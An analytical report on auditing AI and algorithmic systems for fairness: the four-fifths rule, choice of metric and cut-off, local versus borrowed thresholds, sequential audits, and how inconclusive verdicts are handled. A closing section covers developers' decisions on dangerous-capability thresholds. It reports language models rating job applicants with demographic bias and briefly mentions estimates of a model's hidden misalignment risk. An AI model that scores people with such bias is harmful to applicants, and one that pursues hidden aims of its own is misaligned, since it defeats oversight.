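On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that its guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the main federal law against job discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because they made employers liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. The department presumably worries that an employer with a ratio of 0.75 will hire by race until the ratio reaches 0.80.

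The DOJ opinion would leave a much smaller role for statistics. According to the Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the opinion treats disparate impact as a way to uncover intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a challenged practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. But according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII.

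OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations through an interim rule that took effect on 31 July. That rule covers federal jobs, while private employers fall under the EEOC's version of the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to rescind its version in November, effective January 2027. By October the rescission had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by 6 December 2026, so the four-fifths rule is still formally in place for private employers.

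It already matters less in practice. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. The commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected, pointing to the growing use of AI in employment decisions.

An employer whose tool passed at 0.80 could once reasonably expect that federal agencies would not treat the tool's selection rates as evidence of discrimination. If the EEOC no longer investigates disparate impact, an employer using a tool at 0.79 faces little more risk from the agency than one using a tool at 0.81. The remaining risk comes from private lawsuits and from state and local agencies. With a large number of applicants, a tool with a ratio of 0.87 could pass an audit and still produce the statistically significant difference in selection rates that a rejected applicant needs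 to start a case.

National Law Review notes that courts may still find parts of the guidelines persuasive after the EEOC withdraws them. An auditor could keep using 0.80, but she would have to defend it as her own choice because she could no longer call it the federal standard. New York's requirement to publish impact ratios would not change.

### Choices made before anyone applies the threshold

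Even a threshold that everyone accepts leaves several decisions to the auditor, starting with which gap to measure. The income-prediction model that did well on statistical parity and badly on equal opportunity was one of eight that Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained, four on each of two datasets. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the gap between men and women, the verdicts are:

| Dataset and model | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
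|---|---|---|
| Adult, carefully trained, constrained | 0.004 (pass) | 0.323 (fail) |
| Adult, briefly trained, constrained | 0.142 (fail) | 0.021 (pass) |
| Adult, carefully trained | 0.172 (fail) | 0.075 (fail) |
| Adult, briefly trained | 0.171 (fail) | 0.082 (fail) |
| Census survey, carefully trained, constrained | 0.029 (pass) | 0.061 (fail) |
| Census survey, briefly trained, constrained | 0.082 (fail) | 0.001 (pass) |
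| Census survey, carefully trained | 0.092 (fail) | 0.020 (pass) |
| Census survey, briefly trained | 0.089 (fail) | 0.009 (pass) |

Six of the eight models pass one test and fail the other, and none passes both. The "constrained" models had to predict high incomes for men and women at similar rates, though the briefly trained ones still missed the tolerance. When one group has more high earners, a model that predicts high incomes at equal rates must find a smaller share of that group's high earners or wrongly include a larger share of the other group's low earners. If a regulator sets a tolerance of 0.05 without naming the measure, most of these verdicts depend on which measure the auditor chooses.

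Whether a system passes can also depend on whether the auditor measures the gap as a ratio or a difference. In the Illinois car insurance audit, 17 insurers passed a limit on the ratio between prices but failed a limit on the difference. A ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. The earlier tool that accepts 90% of one group and 78% of another has a ratio of 0.87 for acceptances and 0.45 for rejections (10% and 22%).

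Tools that output scores require one more choice, the score at which a candidate counts as selected. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. They then compared selection rates with three different cut-offs:

| Candidates counted as selected | Race | Sex |
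|---|---|---|
| Rated 5 | Black and Hispanic applicants selected more often than White applicants | Women selected more often than men |
| Rated 4 or 5 | White applicants selected more often | Nearly equal |
| Rated 3, 4 or 5 | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |

The estimates were imprecise, so the reversal by race could be partly chance, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model. Selection rates were nearly equal at the lowest cut-off because almost everyone was selected; nobody received a 1 and few received a 2. The same would be true of any model that gave so few people low scores.

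A short calculation shows how much the cut-off can matter without any noise. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower:

| Share of all candidates selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.70 |

New York's rules use the median for tools that output scores, which corresponds to the middle row. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates could publish a ratio of 0.85 while its actual selections had a ratio of 0.70.

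None of these ratios shows why the groups differ. Gaebler and colleagues therefore changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex in each application and asked eight language models to rate the altered versions. The models generally rated women and racial minorities moderately higher than men and White applicants with the same qualifications. An auditor who used only the middle cut-off would have reported that White applicants were selected more often and might have suspected a bias in their favour.

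### Why a fair system can score above zero

Even after a regulator has settled the measure, the cut-off and the threshold, the threshold may be wrong for the next place where an auditor uses it. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) study this problem for decisions that depend on where people live, as in credit, insurance and policing.

Their score compares pairs of people with similar qualifications, after removing the part of those qualifications explained by location. A pair counts against the system if the two get different outcomes and the worse one goes to the person whose neighbourhood has more members of the protected group (for example, an ethnic minority):

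score = Σ w |π₁ − π₂| Δ / Σ w

The sums are over all pairs. The weight w is larger when the two people's qualifications are more alike. Each π is the probability that a resident of that person's area belongs to the protected group. Δ is 1 if the pair counts against the system and 0 otherwise.

Even a fair lender will score above zero. Suppose two equally qualified applicants each have a 20% chance of refusal, and the protected group makes up 60% of residents in the first applicant's area and 20% in the second's. The chance that the lender refuses the first and accepts the second is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. That outcome adds the difference between the areas, 0.4, to the numerator (with a weight of 1), so its average contribution is 0.16 × 0.4, or 0.064. The opposite outcome is just as likely, but it adds zero instead of subtracting 0.4, so the two do not cancel.

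If the areas were 45% and 35% protected, the same fair lender's pair would add only 0.016. A fair system's score therefore depends on how segregated the city is and how often people are refused.

Legitimate regional differences make a lender's score vary more. Suppose a factory closes and loan defaults rise in the surrounding district. A lender may reasonably refuse more people there. Its score then rises if many members of the protected group live nearby and falls if they live across town. Jafta and colleagues call these differences "benign clustering", though whether a particular difference is benign is a matter of judgement and cannot be determined from the data.

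### Borrowing a threshold from other cities

Nobody knows for certain which real lenders are fair, so Jafta and colleagues built artificial cities of 800 residents and made lending decisions fair in some and unfair in others. They set a threshold that only 5% of 2,000 fair cities without benign clustering exceeded. Then they applied it to about 500 fair cities with benign clustering, as a regulator might if it published one national threshold.

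They compared this borrowed threshold with local calibration, which works as follows:

1. The auditor fits a model of how a fair system would decide in this city, using people's qualifications and a smooth map of the regional differences that the regulator considers legitimate.
2. She uses the model to generate 499 sets of fair decisions for the same residents.
3. She calculates the score for each set.
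4. She flags the real system if its score is high enough that no more than about 5% of fair results would match or exceed it.

The study ran each method twice, once with the true make-up of every area and the true qualifications of every resident, and once with estimates, which are all a real auditor would have.

| | Borrowed threshold | Local calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities flagged, true values known | 21.0% | 6.2% |
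| Fair cities flagged, values estimated | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair cities detected, true values known | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Unfair cities detected, values estimated | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The borrowed threshold was supposed to flag 5% of fair systems but flagged up to four times as many. Local calibration brought the rate back close to 5% but missed more unfair systems. The paper's summary mentions the modest fall in detection from 27.4% to 22.4%, which occurred where false flags fell from 9.2% to 3.4%. Detection dropped by more than a third where false flags fell from 21.0%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because flagging fewer systems of every kind also means catching fewer unfair ones.

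More data only slightly reduced the share of fair systems that the borrowed threshold flagged, from 25.0% in cities of 400 residents to 21.0% in cities of 800 and 17.8% in cities of 1,600. A larger sample reduces the noise within a city, but it doesn't remove the accidental overlap between regional differences and the protected group's neighbourhoods.

Two of the artificial cities show the problem most clearly. The borrowed threshold was 0.0441.

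| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Fair | Unfair |
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average for a fair system in that city | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Local calibration | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Borrowed threshold | Flagged | Not flagged |

No other single threshold would have worked for both cities. City A's fair system scores higher than City B's unfair one, so any threshold low enough to flag City B would also flag City A. Jafta and colleagues chose these cities to illustrate the point, so the pair doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Even with local calibration, an auditor working from estimates caught only about one unfair system in five, so a system that isn't flagged hasn't been shown to be fair.

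The exact percentages come from one measure and one kind of simulated city, and they don't transfer directly to hiring audits. But the impact ratio has a related weakness, because chance lowers it more when there are many small groups. A fair employer with six small groups of applicants is therefore more likely to fall below a threshold of 0.80 than one with two large groups.

### The case for a common number

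People who defend fixed thresholds can accept all this and still prefer one. A vendor that knows the limit is 0.80 can test its product before selling it, and a small agency can check the result with a calculator. A common threshold is also hard to dispute, whereas if every city sets its own, a company that fails can always argue that the auditor calculated the threshold badly. National Law Review makes a similar point about the withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines, saying that employers can still be sued but have lost the standard method they used to defend their hiring tests.

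Local calibration also depends heavily on a judgement of its own. Somebody must decide how much regional variation is legitimate. Jafta and colleagues represent the permitted variation with a grid laid over the city, where a finer grid lets a fair system differ between smaller areas. They tried several grids, with the true values known:

| Regional variation treated as fair | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities detected |
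|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| 2 × 2 grid | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 × 3 grid | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.6% | 11.0% |

A lender that persuaded the regulator to use a 5 × 5 grid instead of a 3 × 3 one would cut its chance of being caught by about two-thirds. The request could sound reasonable, since local economies do differ. City B's flag might also disappear with a finer grid. No single grid suits every audit. In a further set of simulations, the 3 × 3 grid flagged 5.0% of fair cities with 400 residents but 10.2% of those with 1,600, because the grid only roughly matched the real regional pattern and the mismatch was easier to detect in larger samples.

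Jafta and colleagues answer that regulators should standardise the procedure. The regulator would fix the permitted variation before anyone sees the outcomes, and the report would also give the verdicts under a slightly coarser and a slightly finer grid. This would stop a lender from choosing its grid after a bad result, but not from lobbying for a lenient one beforehand. Companies can also try to influence a fixed threshold before the regulator adopts it.

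The better choice depends partly on what the threshold is for. The four-fifths rule sets how large a disparity should cause concern, and a legislature can reasonably want that limit to be the same everywhere. The threshold that failed in the simulations was meant to separate unfair systems from the scores that fair ones produce by chance, so it has to change with the population. A regulator could keep a common limit by applying it to how far a system exceeds the local fair average. City A exceeds its average by 0.0013 and City B by 0.0042, so on this measure the unfair system at least looks worse than the fair one. The regulator would still have to allow for sampling error and defend its choice of grid, and a lender entering a new city could not calculate its result until it had made enough decisions there.

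## How often audits end inconclusive and who bears the doubt

Even when the threshold is settled, an auditor may not gather enough evidence to tell whether a system meets it. How often this happens depends on how far the system is from the threshold, how many queries she can make and how much proof her decision rule requires. What happens to the system after an inconclusive audit is a policy choice that determines whether the company or the people affected by the system bear the doubt.

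### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An auditor who fixes her sample size in advance often collects more data than she needs. If a lender approves 60% of men and 20% of women, she will know that the gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 points long before her 4,000th test profile. In a sequential audit, she checks the evidence after every query and stops when it is strong enough. The version that Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested works like this:

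1. The auditor submits a randomly chosen profile and records the system's decision.
2. She finds the two approval rates, one per group, that best explain all the decisions so far with a gap outside the tolerance. She does the same for a gap within it.
3. She divides the likelihood of the data under the first explanation by the likelihood under the second. This is the likelihood ratio.
4. If the ratio reaches 16, she stops and reports a violation. If it falls to 0.21, she stops and reports compliance.
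5. Otherwise she makes another query. If she runs out of queries or profiles first, she reports that the audit is inconclusive.

The two boundaries come from the nominal risks of 5% for failing a compliant system (α) and 20% for passing a violating one (β):

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

lower boundary = β / (1 − α) = 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21

A verdict of violation therefore requires evidence of 16 to 1 in its favor, while a verdict of compliance requires a little under 5 to 1. The statistician Abraham Wald devised these formulas in the 1940s for choosing between two exact hypotheses, such as a gap of 0 and a gap of 10 points. Here each hypothesis covers a range of gaps, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the boundaries as working limits and do not guarantee the error rates.

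Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and, after 200 queries, the lender has approved 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women. The best-fitting rates outside the tolerance are the observed ones, 30% and 15%. The best-fitting rates within it are about 24.6% and 19.6%. The data are 4.3 times as likely under the first pair, so the auditor continues. If the observed rates are the same after 400 queries, the ratio will be 4.3 squared, or about 19, and she can report a violation.

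A pass can take longer. If the lender approved exactly 30% of each group, she would need about 1,050 queries, because a gap of zero is only 5 points from the tolerance. If the measured gap stayed at exactly 5 points, the ratio would stay at 1 however many queries she made.

### Eight audits repeated twenty times

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the method on four of their income-prediction models, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a budget of 4,000 queries. They audited each model on both the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap, and repeated each audit 20 times with the profiles in a different order. They knew the true gaps from the full test data, so they could check the verdicts:

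| True gap | Measure and dataset | Fail | Pass | Inconclusive | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.172 | Statistical parity, Adult | 20 | 0 | 0 | 191 |
| 0.171 | Statistical parity, Adult | 20 | 0 | 0 | 215 |
| 0.092 | Statistical parity, census survey | 15 | 0 | 5 | 2,349 |
| 0.089 | Statistical parity, census survey | 14 | 0 | 6 | 2,412 |
| 0.082 | Equal opportunity, Adult | 6 | 0 | 14 | 2,492 |
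| 0.075 | Equal opportunity, Adult | 4 | 0 | 16 | 2,751 |
| 0.020 | Equal opportunity, census survey | 0 | 14 | 6 | 2,711 |
| 0.009 | Equal opportunity, census survey | 2 | 18 | 0 | 1,257 |

The auditor reached a verdict on the largest gaps after about 200 queries, 5% of the budget. For gaps of 0.075 and 0.082, both at least 1.5 times the tolerance, she reached no verdict in 80% and 70% of the runs, respectively.

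An equal opportunity audit uses only people who actually earned more than $50,000. The Adult test data contained 3,362 of them, fewer than the 4,000 queries allowed, so the auditor had queried every one of them in all 30 inconclusive runs. She could have calculated the gap exactly and seen that it was above 0.05, but her rule gave no verdict because its formula treats the 3,362 people as a sample from a larger population.

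A regulator who wants to know how the model will treat future applicants has reason for that doubt. But Pitsiorlas and colleagues define compliance by the gap among the people in the test data, and no doubt remained about that gap.

The ten runs that did fail these two models also depended partly on luck. The averages imply that they stopped after roughly 310 queries for one model and 460 for the other. The evidence from all 3,362 people was too weak to reach the boundary, so the people who happened to come first in those runs must have shown a stronger disparity than the whole group.

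The study compared the sequential method with a simpler one, in which the auditor uses the whole budget and checks whether the measured gap is above 0.05. The simpler method was right every time on the two Adult equal opportunity tasks, but it could hardly have been wrong there, since it measured the gap on the same 3,362 people the study used to determine the correct answer. The other six tasks are a fairer comparison because their pools were larger than the budget. On those tasks, the simpler method was right in 95% to 100% of runs. The sequential auditor reached the right verdict in 70% to 100% of runs, using between 5% and 68% as many queries as the simpler method.

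More access to the model can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In the statistical parity audits on the census survey, an auditor who saw only the model's decisions needed about 2,400 queries on average, while one who saw its logits, the raw numbers from which it computes a probability, needed about 700. But in the equal opportunity audits on the same data, auditors who saw decisions usually passed the models, while those who saw logits usually reached no verdict. Auditing with logits is also indirect, because the regulator limited the gap in decisions, not the gap in average logits.

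### How to count the audits without a verdict

Across the eight tasks, the sequential auditor was right 111 times, wrong twice and inconclusive 47 times. Her error rate could be any of these:

- 31%, if an inconclusive verdict counts as an error
- 1.3%, if only wrong verdicts count, as a share of all 160 audits
- 1.8%, if only wrong verdicts count, as a share of the 113 audits that reached one

Pitsiorlas and colleagues use the first method when they compare accuracy. By that method, the auditor is only 20% accurate on the model with a gap of 0.075, worse than a coin toss, even though she never passed that model. The other two methods have the opposite weakness, because an auditor who never reached a verdict would have no errors among all her audits, and her error rate among conclusive audits would be undefined.

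Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, recommend that researchers who test an audit method report wrong verdicts both as a share of all audits and as a share of conclusive ones. They simulated audits of whether updating a model had changed its equal opportunity gap. The auditor compares the updated model with the original on the same people over ten periods and calculates a 95% interval for the average change. As under the interval rule, she reaches a verdict only if the whole interval lies below −0.5 percentage points (a reduction), above +0.5 (an increase), or between the two (a change too small to matter).

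They calculated the interval in three ways, all using the bootstrap, which redraws the sample thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies. The "percentile" interval covers the middle 95% of the redrawn estimates. The "basic" interval flips that interval around the original estimate. For example, if the estimate is 2 and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 3, the basic interval runs from 1 to 4. The result would be inconclusive with the percentile interval but show an increase with the basic one, although both have the same width and come from the same data.

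In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, this choice made a large difference:

| Interval | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Wrong, of all audits | Wrong, of conclusive audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| Basic, with smaller redrawn samples | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 3.2% | 11.2% |

A company choosing a method by how often it reaches a verdict would prefer the last one, which did so seven times as often as the first. But about one in nine of its verdicts was wrong, and some of the errors were falsely reassuring. In one audit, the gap had grown by 2.1 points, but the sample showed a reduction of 1.9. The percentile interval was inconclusive, while the last method's verdict was that the gap had shrunk.

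The two error rates differ because of a simple relationship:

share of conclusive audits that are wrong = share of all audits that are wrong / share of audits that are conclusive

A valid 95% interval keeps wrong verdicts to at most 5% of all audits. If only one audit in ten is conclusive, up to half of the conclusive verdicts could still be wrong. Ceross and Zhu found a more extreme case among their small-sample simulations, in which the gap had truly grown by 2 points. The percentile interval was inconclusive in 1,997 of 2,000 audits and wrong in the other three, so its error rate was 0.15% among all audits but 100% among conclusive ones.

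These are simulations of selected settings, and the ranking of the methods changed in others. Both error rates matter whatever the ranking. An agency that commissions hundreds of audits can use errors as a share of all audits to estimate how many mistakes it will have to deal with. Errors as a share of conclusive audits are more useful to someone reading a single published verdict, since she will never see the inconclusive audits if companies don't publish them.

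### Too little data, unfinished work and refused access

Besides a small sample or refused access, a mishap during the audit can leave an auditor without a verdict. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* proposes separating "audit incomplete" from "statistical uncertainty" and includes an example of each. Its protocol tests whether an AI research agent got its result by learning from experiments. In one part, some copies of the agent receive true experimental results and others receive uninformative replies. A separate check on 60 pairs of runs confirms that two kinds of uninformative reply lead to similar success rates, with the whole interval for the difference within 10 percentage points of zero.

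In an audit based on yacht data, a protected record had changed in one of the 60 pairs, so the researchers labelled the result "audit incomplete". In another, based on radar data, all 60 pairs were usable, but the researchers labelled the result "statistical uncertainty" because the interval ran from −9.5 to 12.9 points, slightly past the limit. The obvious remedies are to repeat the damaged check in the first case and run more pairs in the second.

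However, one label may not cover every reason an audit did not pass. In the yacht audit, the agent succeeded in 9 of 30 runs with true results and in none with uninformative replies. The interval for that difference ran from −8 to 57 points, and the protocol required the lower end to be at least 30, so repairing the damaged check would not have produced a pass. The report should have given both the damaged check and the low end of the interval as reasons, since a reader who saw only "audit incomplete" might expect a pass once the work was finished.

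Some audits can't produce a pass however well the system does. In two of the protocol's other audits, the lower end had to be at least 51 points. With 30 pairs of runs, the agent needed at least 28 clear wins for true results. With 20 pairs, even 20 wins would have fallen short. An auditor can calculate this before starting and tell the client if the planned sample is too small.

The protocol also has a "not evaluated" label for an optional part that the auditor left out or could not start because an earlier requirement was not met. This stops a company from presenting a test nobody ran as one that found no problem.

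Financial auditors have a well-established way to report missing evidence. Under international auditing standards, an auditor who finds serious and widespread errors in a company's accounts gives an "adverse opinion". If she can't get enough evidence to rule out such errors, she gives a "disclaimer of opinion", which means that she expresses no opinion on the accounts, and she must explain why. If the company's managers restricted her access to evidence, she must ask them to lift the restriction, and she may have to resign if they refuse.

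A disclaimer means that the auditor could not form an opinion, not that the accounts are wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept accounts with a disclaimer, so hiding records to avoid an adverse opinion does not help a listed company. AI audits could also separate disclaimers from adverse opinions, but this would have little effect unless a regulator or customer refused to accept reports without an opinion.

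### What happens to the system in the meantime

An inconclusive verdict leaves at least four options, each of which gives companies a different reason to supply data or withhold it:

| What follows | Who benefits from the doubt | Does it pay to have little data? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a pass | The company | Yes, if the company expects to fail |
| Treat it as a fail | People the system might harm, and rivals with more data | No |
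| Collect more data | The company if the system stays in use, and the people at risk if it does not | Yes, if the system stays in use and there is no deadline |
| Allow use under conditions | Both sides in part | Only if the conditions cost less than the data |

The sequential audits show how much the choice between the first two rows matters. If the regulator had treated "inconclusive" as a pass, the model with a gap of 0.075 would have stayed in use after 80% of its audits, despite exceeding the tolerance. If she had treated it as a fail, that model would have been withdrawn after every audit, but the model with a gap of only 0.020 would also have been withdrawn after 30% of its audits.

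Treating an inconclusive result as a fail gives companies the strongest reason to produce evidence but, like an equivalence test, is hard on small employers. A regulator could reduce this problem by considering why the audit was inconclusive. It could fail a company that refused access, because the company could have prevented the doubt. Allowing more time would be fairer when an employer had few applicants.

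An auditor who collects more data by starting afresh each time gives an unfair system more chances to pass by luck. If a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one audit, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent audits. Sequential methods can account for repeated analyses of the same growing sample, and *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* also requires the auditor to count every audit she starts, including unfinished ones, against a fixed allowance for error.

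*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) gives a rule for choosing among such responses. Fan and Wang want companies to consider the size of the measured gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. The rule recommends mitigating the gap, collecting more data, monitoring the system or taking no action. How much evidence each response requires depends on the situation, including the drawbacks of acting and of waiting.

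They applied it to 38 fairness audits of standard datasets and compared it with a rule that looks only at the measured gap:

| Recommendation based on the gap alone | Recommendation with all the evidence | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Mitigate | 8 |
| Mitigate | Collect more data | 20 |
| Mitigate | Monitor | 4 |
| No action | Monitor | 2 |
| No action | No action | 4 |

So for more than half the audits, the recommendation changed from fixing the model to learning more about it. Nobody knows the right answer for these datasets, so the table can't show whether the recommendations improved. In simulations, where the truth was known, the full rule reduced the rate of false alarms from 37% to 4% and the rate of missed bias from 16% to 5%. The average loss from its decisions fell by only 19%, probably because waiting also counts as a loss.

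Fan and Wang also found that when serious bias was rare in the simulations, evidence built up slowly and the rule acted too late. Its decisions led to losses 54.5% higher than those of the best possible rule for that setting, though still lower than those from decisions based on the gap alone. For rare but severe harms, they suggest pooling data from other sources, deliberately sampling the affected group, or acting as a precaution before the usual evidence is in.

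A verdict of "collect more data" also doesn't settle whether the system keeps running. If the system stays in use and the gap is real, the disadvantaged group continues to be harmed during the delay. A regulator could instead allow use under conditions, such as having a person review every rejection, and set a date by which the company must produce the missing evidence. The conditions have to be burdensome enough that the company would rather supply the data.

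### When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability

Companies that build the most advanced AI models face the same question when they judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They usually assess their own models, with some outside testing, so these judgements are not independent audits. But some have adopted rules under which doubt counts against them.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that its policy required the higher standard if a model reached a capability threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy also required it if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold. Anthropic had made that determination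 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

The safeguards included automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make the model harder to steal. Anthropic described the decision as proactive and said it might relax the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

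This is close to treating an inconclusive result as a fail, but in practice the policy allowed conditional use, because Anthropic could sell Opus 4 as long as it kept the safeguards in place. The company had a reason to keep testing, since only better evidence could remove that requirement. The safeguards also affected users, whose harmless questions were occasionally blocked by the filters.

Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy did not publicly define that level, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define it by the time a model reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even if the revision was justified, outsiders can't check whether a model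 is below a threshold they haven't seen.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety policy. The company defined "High" as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but it applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. As with Opus 4, the rating determined which protections the product needed and did not mean that the developer had measured the dangerous ability.

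### Below the threshold, with some uncertainty

By 2026, Anthropic was reporting doubts about whether its models had crossed a higher threshold, but it no longer treated them as if they had. Its policy now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

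Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2. But it calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged that the next version was also below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.

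The 2025 wording would have put more weight on that uncertainty. A company that must show a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold can't easily rely on a judgement it describes as much less clear than before. The later decisions may still have been reasonable, since the models already had strong safeguards and the higher threshold concerns a much rarer skill. But readers can no longer assume that doubt about a threshold leads to the next level of protection.

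Doubt did count against the developer on a different question in the September card. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own, from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain. A scale with several levels allows this kind of adjustment, but with a single threshold the extra uncertainty might not have changed the result.

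A developer can also reach a conclusion by comparing a model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reasons that the model is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying alignment properties. The comparison saves effort, but if Anthropic underestimated Fable 5, it may have underestimated Opus 5 as well.

Some reports present their conclusions as an argument, so critics can dispute a particular step, which they can't do with a bare pass. The contents page of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists a series of claims, each with its own degree of confidence. One is that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and a supporting claim is that it is only "somewhat unlikely" on the evidence from one kind of experiment. The report also records that Anthropic had changed its thresholds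 for automated AI research and novel weapons since the previous edition, so a model that stays below the threshold in both reports has not necessarily met the same standard twice.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards in detail, agrees with the decision but not with how the company makes such decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the scores rise with each model and Anthropic then makes a judgement call. He asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without an answer, a developer can decide after each round of tests that the latest increase was not enough. He disagrees with another judgement in the same card, because he thinks the model should have crossed a separate threshold for speeding up AI research.

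The release of that model is another example of use under conditions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields must apply for access. Anthropic can therefore set different conditions for different users and doesn't need one verdict that suits them all.

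Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doubt counts against the developer more systematically. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define in advance how much risk they will accept and apply that limit with a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model's abilities after testing, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that people find ways around.

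This resembles the guard band that a measurement laboratory leaves between a result and the limit. But a laboratory can calculate its guard band from the known uncertainty of its instruments, and nobody has a comparable figure for how much ability a test has missed. Repeating a test doesn't help if the testers are asking the wrong questions. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so each developer has to propose and justify one, and a developer that is too confident in its own tests will probably propose one that is too small.

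## How readers and audited companies respond to verdicts and scores

People who favour verdicts expect most readers to ignore or misread a score, while people who favour scores expect companies facing a pass mark to do only enough to pass. Experiments and market data can test both predictions, but no published experiment appears to have compared what readers do when some are given an AI audit result as a verdict and others are given the same result as a score. The closest studies tested simple labels on imaginary AI products. The evidence on restaurants and refrigerators is better, but it applies to AI audits only by analogy.

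### Labels on AI products

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. Some participants saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, the label raised intention by 2.2 points, and a version that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

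Both groups came from social media and direct messages. In a third experiment, with 846 people chosen to represent the British population, the longer label had an effect of only about half a point. People who had seen a certified system also trusted an uncertified one less.

Other experiments found almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people how much of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance they would let a financial adviser invest. On average, people entrusted €51,700 to an AI adviser with no quality assurance, €54,500 to one certified by TÜV (a German testing organisation known for car inspections), and €56,000 to one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But the description of the certificate also warned that it did not ensure the adviser worked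 correctly, which may have reduced its effect.

Readers' trust may depend more on who issues a verdict than on the verdict itself. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but increased it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. A PASS might therefore do little to reassure readers who have never heard of the auditing firm.

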